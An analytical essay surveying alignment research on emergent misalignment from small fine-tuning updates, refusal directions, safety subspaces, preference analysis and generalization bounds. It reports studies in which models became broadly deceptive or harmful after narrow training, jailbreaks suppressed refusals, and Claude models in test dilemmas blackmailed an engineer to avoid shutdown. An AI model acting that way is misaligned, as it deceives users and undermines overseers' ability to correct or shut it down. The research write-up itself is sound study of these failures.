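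Very small updates can produce emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed this in 2025 with rank-one adapters, and Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice. Their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to harmful requests on a standard jailbreak test hardly changed.

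A rank-one adapter may also produce only part of the effect. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines a bias towards harmless tasks that appears when a model predicts the user's side of a conversation. In a 14-billion-parameter model, rank-one adapters trained on bad financial or sports advice removed about half of this bias, while rank-32 adapters removed far more.

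A model trained only on bad financial advice could in principle learn to give bad advice about money and nothing else. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one. They found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of both efficiency and stability, according to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They hoped that one run would learn the advice equally well with less harm elsewhere, but they found no clear example, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they added test questions. They varied only the schedule, so other training methods might still find a narrower solution.

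### A simple instruction that points to complicated values

One forum participant responded to the first results with a hypothesis that fits the optimist's case well. The participant argued that a model's understanding of human values is surely complex and spread over at least millions of parameters, but that the directive to do whatever the model understands as good could be much simpler. Training on insecure code would then reverse the directive without changing the understanding, because "do bad things" is easier to learn than the specific habit of writing insecure code.

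This hypothesis resembles beren's view and, like it, does not need premise 2. An adapter with a higher rank has more room to learn the specific habit, so the hypothesis usefully predicts that broad misalignment will be strongest at low rank.

This prediction held when Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters of different ranks and sampled 800 answers from each model. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4 per cent at rank 1, 7.4 per cent at rank 8, 5.1 per cent at rank 32 and 1.3 per cent at rank 64. In separate runs with full fine-tuning, it was 0.3 per cent. Meanwhile, the models tended to write more insecure code as the rank rose, although this trend was noisy.

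The prediction does not hold in general. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the rate of misaligned answers stayed at about 2 per cent or less at every adapter rank. When Drake and Eberstadt replaced the code with bad medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model gave about 22 per cent misaligned answers, although full fine-tuning has more room to learn a specific habit than any adapter. The experiment on the bias towards harmless tasks also goes against the prediction, since the higher-rank adapters had the larger effect.

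Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model at each rank, and they attribute the result to both rank and how far training had gone. The rank-64 adapters always fitted the training data better than the rank-one adapters did. At a low learning rate, the rank-one adapter learned nothing and produced no broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model falls back on general malice when the narrow task is far from what it already represents and the update is too constrained to learn the task directly. If so, a very small update may affect more behaviours than a larger one, because it can't change them separately.

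### How tightly behaviours move together

Most of these experiments reduce misalignment to a single rate, so they can't show whether different kinds of bad behaviour increased together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They divided the change in each behaviour's rate by the largest increase possible, so a behaviour that rose from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5.

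To estimate how many independent patterns these changes contained, they found the main patterns of variation and calculated

effective dimension = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²),

where p₁ is the share of the variation that the first pattern accounts for, p₂ the share for the second, and so on. Eight equally important patterns would give 8, and a single pattern would give 1. Domingues and colleagues got 1.63. When they shuffled the behaviour labels, which destroys any real connection between behaviours, they got 7.38. The first pattern accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation, and in it all eight behaviours got worse together.

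The figure of 1.63 mostly reflects differences between models, so it doesn't establish that the eight requirements are really fewer than two. Before calculating it, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average, which removed the differences between kinds of training data. The eight models differed enormously in susceptibility, with average changes ranging from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. With such a range, a pattern in which some models change more on everything was almost bound to dominate. The figure therefore doesn't show in how many directions different training data could push one particular model.

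Even where behaviours are strongly coupled on average, one of them can go wrong almost alone. In the remaining variation, the second pattern was mostly deception and the third mostly weapons. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by 0.425 of the available room, while none of the other seven behaviours rose by more than 0.066. Deception started at 70 per cent in this model, so the rise was about 12 percentage points. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

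Some models hardly show this coupling between behaviours. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on the insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both runs. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among their models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. Any claim that alignment has few independent constraints because behaviours change together would therefore have to specify which models it applies to.

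### Where the linear picture works and where it fails

The formula JPz assumes that behaviours keep responding to the trainable numbers in the same way throughout training. Nadaf's experiments give this some support. For 75 groups of questions unrelated to code, Nadaf used the first training step to calculate how much training would favour a misaligned answer over an aligned one. These calculations, which amount to entries in JP, correlated at between 0.77 and 0.80 with the changes that training produced, and the relationship was nearly the same after 20 steps as after 375. However, training on the educational code also shifted the answers, so much of the forecast consisted of identifying questions on which any training would move the model.

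Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit the formula less well. If a model moved along one fixed direction, the trained skill and the broad misalignment should grow together from the start. But in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, when its alignment score still did not differ significantly from that of the copy trained on secure code. The misalignment came later, either because the direction of training changed or because the broad behaviour appeared only once the parameters had moved far enough. In most cases where misalignment occurred, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill, so the coupling depended partly on how long training continued.

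Even an entirely harmless correction can change other behaviours. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a lower limit on how much this must happen. Let r₀ be the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to remove from its training examples, and let σ be the most that those outputs can change when the parameters move by one unit. The parameters then have to move a distance of at least r₀/σ. When there are few training examples, ordinary training moves the parameters almost entirely within the space spanned by the examples' own gradients, which are the directions in which the outputs on those examples change fastest. Let γ be the smallest typical change in other outputs that a one-unit movement within this space can cause. It follows that

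mean squared change in other outputs ≥ (γ × r₀/σ)².

Suppose r₀ is 1, σ is 2 and γ is 0.6. The parameters have to move by at least 0.5, so the other outputs typically change by at least 0.3. If every output were ten times as sensitive to the parameters, σ would be 20 and γ would be 6. The parameters would need to move only a tenth as far, but the other outputs would still typically change by at least 0.3. So the small size of an update is not evidence that it affected few behaviours.

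This calculation is exact for a linear model trained on squared errors. For other networks, Awasthi and colleagues proved a similar bound that holds if the gradients change little during training. The bound gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because γ is set by the available direction that affects other outputs least. It may therefore be of little use for 6,000 examples of insecure code. The experiments that support it used linear and other simple models. Spillover here also includes improvements to other outputs.

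*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* considers a case in which fine-tuning on mathematics problems makes a model less safe, although the linear picture would predict no harm. Suppose a model's safety depends on d sensitive directions among its n parameters. A random update puts about d/n of its squared length into those directions. With 100 sensitive directions and 7 billion parameters, that share is about one in 70 million, so under the linear picture, training on something unrelated should leave safety intact.

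According to the paper, the path of training can bend into the sensitive directions even if the first step avoids them, because the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters move. Under the paper's assumptions, the drift into these directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with the fourth power of time. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the loss of safety by 16. The proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned on the skills in question, which no real model does.

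Nadaf's measurements raise the possibility that the bend isn't always needed. The first training step on ordinary chat had a cosine similarity of 0.023 with the direction that most favours misaligned answers. That is nearly perpendicular, but about 8,000 times the value for a random direction, so harmless data can overlap with sensitive directions from the start. The first step on insecure code overlapped slightly less, at 0.019, so an overlap of this size can't be what makes a model malicious.

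### Whether good behaviour spreads as easily

If behaviours are coupled, repairs should also be easier. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. About 200 examples removed the misalignment, and some of the data that worked was unrelated to alignment. Rao and colleagues at first saw a large drop in misalignment after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, so part of the apparent return to good values may have been a change in style.

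There is also some evidence for the "emergent alignment" that the forum commenter hoped for. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. They used 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The model became safer on a general test and on kinds of harm they had removed from the training data, such as requests about weapons in the harassment data.

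An update could do well on most of these tests just by making refusals more likely, but another finding is harder to explain this way. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the safe responses according to different ethical theories, and the models picked up those theories. A model trained on narrow examples written from a consequentialist point of view, which judges actions by their results, later agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules. These examples taught the model a general outlook as well as a habit of refusing.

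In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, benefits seemed to spread less readily than harm. Before fine-tuning, the eight models had room to improve on deception, flattery and made-up facts. Training on the harmful datasets increased deception by an average of 0.43, flattery by 0.13 and made-up facts by 0.25. Training on the matching good datasets reduced deception by 0.11, left flattery unchanged and increased made-up facts by 0.03. This isn't quite a fair test, because the models may already have been giving answers much like the good ones, which would have left training little to change.

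Coupling therefore partly supports the optimist's premise 2. Among the models that a small update can reach, many behaviours change together, so a developer may be able to correct several at once. But the developer doesn't choose how much each behaviour changes relative to the others. That depends largely on pretraining, and so on which traits tend to occur together in human writing. A good outcome may need a different combination. For instance, politeness often goes with agreement, so training a model to be more considerate could also make it less likely to tell people uncomfortable truths. A test of how considerate it is would show only an improvement.

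## What a single direction for refusal or goodness shows

The forum commenter who inferred from emergent misalignment that morality is simple relied on directions in a model's activations, not in its parameters. Researchers have found such directions for refusal, malice and many other traits, and shifting a model's activations along one of them can change its behaviour on a wide range of prompts. Even if one number controls how cautious or good a model is, whether the model has only one thing to get right depends on how it computes that number.

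### How a direction summarises a judgement

A concept direction is a direction in a model's activations along which a concept appears to vary. The simplest way to estimate one is to compare averages. Suppose a model has three activations, which average (5, 2, 1) over film reviews that praise the film and (1, 2, 4) over reviews that pan it. The difference, (4, 0, −3), is the estimated direction for praise. To score a new review with activations (4, 2, 2), one multiplies each activation by the matching entry in the direction and adds the results, which gives 16 + 0 − 6 = 10. The praise average scores 17 and the pan average scores −8, so the new review is closer to praise.

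An alternative is a linear classifier, which searches for the weights and cut-off that best separate the two sets of examples. It can therefore give less weight to an activation that varies a lot within each set. Both methods pick up any difference between the two sets, so if all the favourable reviews were about comedies, the direction would partly represent comedy.

A score of this kind can summarise any amount of earlier computation. For example, a network's early layers might check each request for 310 unrelated kinds of harm and set one activation to 1 if they find any. Later layers would refuse whenever that activation is 1. A researcher would find a single direction for refusal, because the network makes a single decision about whether to refuse. Setting the activation to 1 would make the network refuse any request, but it would not help the network recognise harm, which depends on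 the 310 checks.

Real models seem to work somewhat like this. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traces the refusal direction back to features in earlier layers and finds that the influential ones depend on the prompt. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 200 prompts each. They chose the prompts so that each model wrongly answered half of the harmful ones and wrongly refused half of the harmless ones, which made its initial accuracy 50 per cent. They then strengthened the activations along each of 11 refusal directions. In most cases the models refused nearly all the prompts, both harmful and harmless, so accuracy stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent. Weaker changes also increased refusals of both kinds of prompt.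 The directions controlled how readily a model refused, but barely helped it tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In the discussion under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, the commenter came to describe the goodness direction as "a projection of our concept of goodness onto a linearly represented scale". Such a projection gives a single number however many things goodness depends on, just as a student's average mark is a single number whether the student took three subjects or thirty.

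### How many directions control refusal

The number of refusal directions researchers report has changed several times since 2024. That year, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled refusal. Intervening on it could make chat models refuse harmless requests or stop refusing harmful ones.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to affect refusal instead of only comparing average activations. In models from three families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. Every mixture is meant to affect refusal, so a cone contains infinitely many refusal directions. The effects became less reliable as the researchers added dimensions, especially in smaller models. They could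 not rule out refusal directions outside these cones, so a better search might find more than five dimensions.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions are not always independent. Intervening on one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore introduced a stricter test, in which intervening on either direction must not change the strength of the other in any layer they examine. Several directions that affected refusal nearly passed this test, though those found later had weaker effects. The number of independent directions therefore depends on how independence is tested.

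The count also depends on which part of refusal one examines. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished a direction for whether a request is harmful from a direction for whether to refuse it. According to *Minionese*, they found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak stops it from refusing. Finding a "goodness" direction is therefore not enough to show that a model is good, because the model can have the right judgement and fail to act on it.

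Joad and colleagues' 11 directions came from different reasons for not complying, such as danger, missing information or a request for something the model cannot do. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct. Strengthening any of them made refusals more common, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. For instance, a direction that came from questions treating the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. The researchers also broke the directions down into finer features and found a small core that all 11 shared, along with many features specific to one or a few kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that some directions change the reason a model gives for refusing, from danger to lack of knowledge or the reverse. These results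 suggest that a single dimension may be enough to describe whether a model refuses, but not why it refuses.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the fewest dimensions that could reliably both induce and suppress refusal. In two models, with three and eight billion parameters, one dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests. This is compatible with the five-dimensional cones, since several directions can each be enough on their own. Wang and colleagues found that different estimation methods did give distinct directions that worked about equally well.

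They also studied refusals unrelated to safety, produced by instructing the model to decline every request. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. This is a problem for premise 2. Refusing everything is about the simplest possible policy, because the model doesn't have to judge the request, whereas refusing only harmful requests requires a complicated judgement. If the number of directions measured how many things a model has to get right, refusing harmful requests should have needed more directions than refusing everything.

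The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues estimated the two sets of directions from different kinds of examples. In the smaller model, interventions on several dimensions also made the text incoherent, so a cleaner method might succeed with fewer than five. But a count that may change this much with the method is also a poor measure of how many constraints aligned values need.

Mistaken refusals may be more complicated than correct ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that when models wrongly refuse harmless requests, it takes substantially more components to account for 80 per cent of the variation in their activations than it does for harmful requests. A developer who studied only harmful requests would underestimate what it takes to refuse at the right times.

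### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety occupies a small subspace of a model's parameters, which a developer could protect while changing the rest. If such a subspace existed, the optimist could try to count its dimensions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for this kind of subspace in five open models with one to seven billion parameters.

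They subtracted each pretrained model's parameters from those of its published assistant version, and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned each assistant on either mathematics problems or harmful responses. The candidate subspace contained about the same share of the update's energy for both kinds of training, and about the same share as random subspaces of equal size. A subspace specific to safety should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update.

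The strongest directions had more effect on behaviour. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B when the researchers kept only part of each update. The mathematics scores are for the model trained on mathematics, and the harmfulness scores, from 1 to 5, are for the model trained on harmful responses.

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics problems solved | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
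| Random half of the alignment directions | 25% | 2.09 |
| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| All of it | 30% | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strengthen useful and harmful learning alike, and so reflect general learning instead of safety. However, the strongest half of the directions produced 52 per cent of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 21 per cent for a random half. The difference was smaller in mathematics, where the strongest half produced 60 per cent of the full gain and a random half produced 50 per cent. Three of the five models show this tendency, so the directions may have some special connection with safety, though they clearly affect other things too.

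In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful responses, with the harmful responses making up a fifth of the data, and then tried to remove the harm. Removing the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random parts, but lowered the mathematics scores faster. So a developer could not use these directions to filter out the harm while preserving the models' mathematical ability.

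The candidate subspace might have been the wrong one, so they also compared the main directions of different updates. Their measure of overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.10. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. It exceeded the overlap between harmful training and alignment training, even though those two push the same behaviour in opposite directions. The harmful and mathematics updates shared a starting point and most training settings, which may explain some of their similarity.

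Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts of each kind. The activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

This last test does not rule out a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose the activations for both kinds of prompt vary along the same 100 directions, and each kind also varies along one direction of its own. The overlap would be 100/101, or 0.99, but a classifier might still separate the two perfectly using the remaining directions. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but deny that this shows a stable subspace containing only safety. Their tests, which cover only linear subspaces, give good reason to doubt that one exists. So the number of dimensions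 that control refusal is not the size of a separate "safety part" of the model, though the lack of such a part doesn't show that safety has many requirements.

### Four components of preference tuning

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), one of the two preference studies that Gunnar_Zarncke's post cites, compares the pretrained version of Llama-3.2-1B with its assistant version on 80 pairs of responses. Human annotators had marked one response in each pair as better. Chaudhury copied the assistant's activations into the pretrained model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

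Most of the effect came from the middle layers. Chaudhury then kept only the four strongest components of the copied activations at one of these layers. The average effect on the log of the relative probability was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. According to the text, the four components held about 15 per cent of the variance, which would mean the other 85 per cent made no difference on this test.

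However, a table in the paper lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986 for the same four components. If that is their share of the variance, they contained nearly all of it, so it is not surprising that they worked as well. The paper also says in one place that the assistant was trained with DPO and in another that it was trained with supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear which kind of training the result applies to. A regression meant to confirm the importance of the middle layers selected only one layer, and its coefficient was negative, meaning that a larger difference between the two models' activations there predicted a smaller effect.

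Chaudhury acknowledges that one pair of models and a small sample are a limited basis for generalising. Even a clean result would show only how much more probability a model assigns to the better of two given responses. It would not show that four components are enough for the model to write good responses itself, or to meet requirements that the 80 pairs did not test.

### What people disagree about and what they all require

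The other study, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), analyses the preferences themselves. It uses 550,000 comparisons in which a person or a language model preferred one response to another. The researchers used a model to turn each response into a list of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, then subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis found the direction along which these differences varied most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each of these directions, called a component, can be used to score new responses.

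Principal component analysis measures variation, which can be very different from what people require. The more people agree about something, the less it contributes to the analysis. Suppose 1,000 people rate the importance of 102 requirements from 0 to 10. They all give 10 to the first hundred, which include not being poisoned and not being enslaved, and they differ only on the last two, humour and brevity. The analysis first subtracts the average rating for each requirement, which leaves zero for everybody on the first hundred. Only the last two still vary, so the analysis finds at most two components, which account for all of the variation. A system could satisfy people's wishes about humour and brevity and still violate all hundred requirements on which they agree.

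Luo and colleagues compared responses instead of people, but requirements can disappear from their analysis in similar ways. If both responses in every pair meet a requirement, the difference between them does not reflect it. If the preferred response is always better by the same amount, subtracting the average difference removes that amount. The method of comparing averages would give this same average difference between preferred and rejected responses as the direction for "preferred". The analysis subtracts it at the start, so it recovers that direction only to the extent that responses also vary along it.

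Rare requirements are nearly as easy to miss. Suppose one requirement makes a difference of 1 in one comparison out of 10,000 and no difference in the rest, so its variance is about 0.0001. Ten ordinary tastes with a variance of 1 each would account for 99.999 per cent of the total, and anyone who stopped counting components once they added little variance would leave out the rare requirement.

An optimist can reasonably reply that a few components sometimes predict judgements on new and varied cases, which they could not do if those judgements were unrelated. Luo and colleagues provide evidence for this. They tested their components on a dataset of comparisons that they had not used in the analysis, covering five tastes: user-friendliness, storytelling, creative language, scientific rigour and humour. For each taste, they used five labelled examples to weight 100 scoring rules, which were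 50 components and their opposites. With features from a two-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 90.0 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for a single scoring rule trained on all 550,000 comparisons. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 93.1 and 84.4 per cent.

Five labels supply at most five bits, and they would not help predict a sixth judgement about humour if such judgements had nothing in common. Luo and colleagues therefore found real structure in these tastes, at least as the models represent them. Part of the gain came from the models' features rather than the components, since the better of two sets of random scoring rules reached 84.8 and 87.5 per cent. The structure also seems to involve more than the handful of patterns the forum commenter expected, because accuracy kept improving until the researchers used about 100 scoring rules.

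The evidence is weaker for safety. Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure on a second dataset, with 15 examples for each category, and found that judgements about safety depended more evenly on the scoring rules than judgements about ordinary chat did. The table gives the accuracy on the safety questions for two reward models, which developers train to score responses, followed by an ordinary assistant.

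| Source of the features | Single trained rule | Random rules | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 75.9% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 89.1% | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B assistant | 69.9% | 75.3% | 78.6% |

With both reward models, the components did slightly worse than random rules. The main patterns in people's preferences may therefore predict what they find funny much better than they predict what they consider unsafe.

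## From test behaviour to outcomes in the world

Premise 3 of the argument from small updates is that what alignment fine-tuning gets right is what an aligned goal needs. Developers mostly see how a model behaves on test prompts, while the older worry about values is about what happens when a capable system acts on its goal. A small update still gives some assurance about cases beyond the training examples, and one can calculate how much.

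### What a small update guarantees

Morris and colleagues' 13-number update has 208 bits, so training could reach at most 2^208 different models. Take any one of these models and test it on n examples drawn at random from some source. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the model's error rate on the examples is lower than its true error rate by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Training looks for a model that does well on the examples, so a useful guarantee has to hold for every reachable model at once. With b bits, the probability that any of them looks better than it is by more than t is at most

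2^b × exp(−2nt²).

Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where the test error is the error rate on new examples from the same source.

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. For 208 bits and δ = 0.05, the added term is √(147.2/15,000), or about 0.10. If the updated model solved 92 per cent of the training problems, it would solve at least 82 per cent of new ones. The same formula gives no guarantee for the 131,072-bit file of a single rank-one adapter, because the added term is 2.46 and an error rate can't exceed 1. An optimist can therefore fairly treat a very small update as evidence that the model learned something general instead of a separate answer to each problem.

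The guarantee requires that the set of reachable models doesn't depend on the fine-tuning examples. TinyLoRA's directions come from the pretrained matrices and random tables, so it meets this condition unless the pretraining data included those examples. In that case, the starting model would already depend on them, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

Aghajanyan and colleagues made a similar connection in 2020. They derived generalization bounds that depend on a task's intrinsic dimension, not the model's parameter count. RoBERTa checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension also did better on new examples, but these were mostly the checkpoints with more pretraining, which could explain both findings.

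Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended this kind of guarantee to models that write their answers with some randomness and may solve a problem on one attempt but not the next. Their proof draws all the random numbers in advance, so that each answer depends only on the problem, those numbers and the update. If the model answers each of m training problems k times, and scores run from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected score on new problems is at least its average training score minus

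(1 + 1/√k) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

C is the size of the compressed update in bits. For a 208-bit update and 7,500 problems, the penalty is about 0.21 with one answer per problem and approaches 0.10 as the number of answers per problem grows.

To get small updates that worked well, Zhu and colleagues first trained an ordinary low-rank adapter by reinforcement learning. They then trained a TinyLoRA update to imitate it and rounded the resulting numbers. The small updates kept 84 to 97 per cent of the larger adapters' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's and within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy.

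These guarantees cover only new cases from the same source as the training examples. For a different source, Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer has a set of labelled examples from that source and did not use them to choose the update. The guarantee then depends not on the size of the update but only on ordinary sampling error, which is about 0.04 for 1,000 examples. Without such examples, there is no guarantee for the new source, even for a one-bit update. Developers cannot collect 1,000 cases in which a system had a real chance to seize power, as they could with new mathematics problems.

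The guarantees also limit only the average error. If the updated model makes no mistakes on the training examples, a sharper bound limits the true error rate to at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For 208 bits and 7,500 examples, this bound is about 2 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 147 million examples.

A capable system can also make rare errors common by searching for the actions it rates highest. Suppose a flaw in a system's goal makes it misjudge one action in 10,000, rating a terrible action above every good one. A test on 310 randomly chosen actions would miss this flaw 97 per cent of the time. But if the system compared 100,000 actions and took the highest-rated one, it would almost certainly choose a terrible action. The error rate among possible actions would be the same in both cases, but the system would not be choosing at random.

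### How far alignment training carries over

No formula predicts whether good behaviour will carry over to a new situation, so developers have to test it. Nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When testers put the models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this gap in the training was largely responsible for the behaviour.

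The first remedy was to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, with responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

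Despite these scores, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained partly on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such dilemmas in its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can hide a problem from developers without solving it.

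They got better results from conversations that looked less like the tests. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on the broader assessment. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

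These experiments support the optimist's hope that a modest amount of training can improve behaviour in very different situations. But they also show that two models can do equally well on a test and behave differently elsewhere, so you can't tell from the test score alone which has learned to behave well more generally. On a test about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, so part of its good behaviour depended on the name.

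Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging evidence. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery, one failure at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, they chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and the agents would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

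Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, developers may learn less from reading what a model writes during a test.

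### How one direction can select many requirements

Fine-tuning data may fit several values equally well, and what a model learned earlier can then determine which one it adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a pretrained Llama model on synthetic documents about cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed only the cheese preferences.

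After fine-tuning, the copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning contributed to this, because copies that had only read the documents showed these values less strongly. But it can't have determined which value each copy adopted, because both copies were fine-tuned on the same data.

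A simple model shows how this could happen with an update of a single number. Suppose pretraining has given a system a rating V for possible outcomes, which depends on 1,000 features of the world. The system scores each action by

score = habit + z × V(outcome),

and fine-tuning can change only z. Raising z from 0 to 1 makes a system that ignored V start to act on it. If V treats all 1,000 features correctly, changing one number has produced a goal that meets 1,000 independent conditions. If V leaves out one feature, the same change produces a goal that fails one of them. Both systems behave identically in every test where the missing feature doesn't vary.

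A small fine-tuning update can therefore depend on many outcome dimensions all being right, even though it sets none of them. Whether a mistake in one dimension would cause a disaster or a modest loss is a separate question.

### What it costs to leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of the L attributes, and the machine pursues that goal as far as it can.

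They proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes. That would increase the machine's score, so the state would not be final.

Ignoring one good may or may not be a disaster, depending on how the goods combine. Suppose a system has a budget of 30 to divide among three goods, and the total value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The best split is 10 each, which gives 3√10, or 9.49. A system that ignores one good spends 15 on each of the others and gets 2√15, or 7.75, a loss of about 18 per cent. If the total value is instead the sum of the logarithms, the best split is still 10 each, which gives 6.91, but as spending on the ignored good approaches zero,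 its logarithm falls without limit, and no amount of the other two goods can make up for that.

The square root might suit three kinds of entertainment, while the logarithm is closer to food, water and air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem makes a similar distinction by identifying when pursuing any incomplete goal for long enough is certain to push the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, moving the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and utility must fall far enough before the missing attribute reaches its minimum. Square roots fail the second condition because the ignored good reaches zero while the result is still tolerable.

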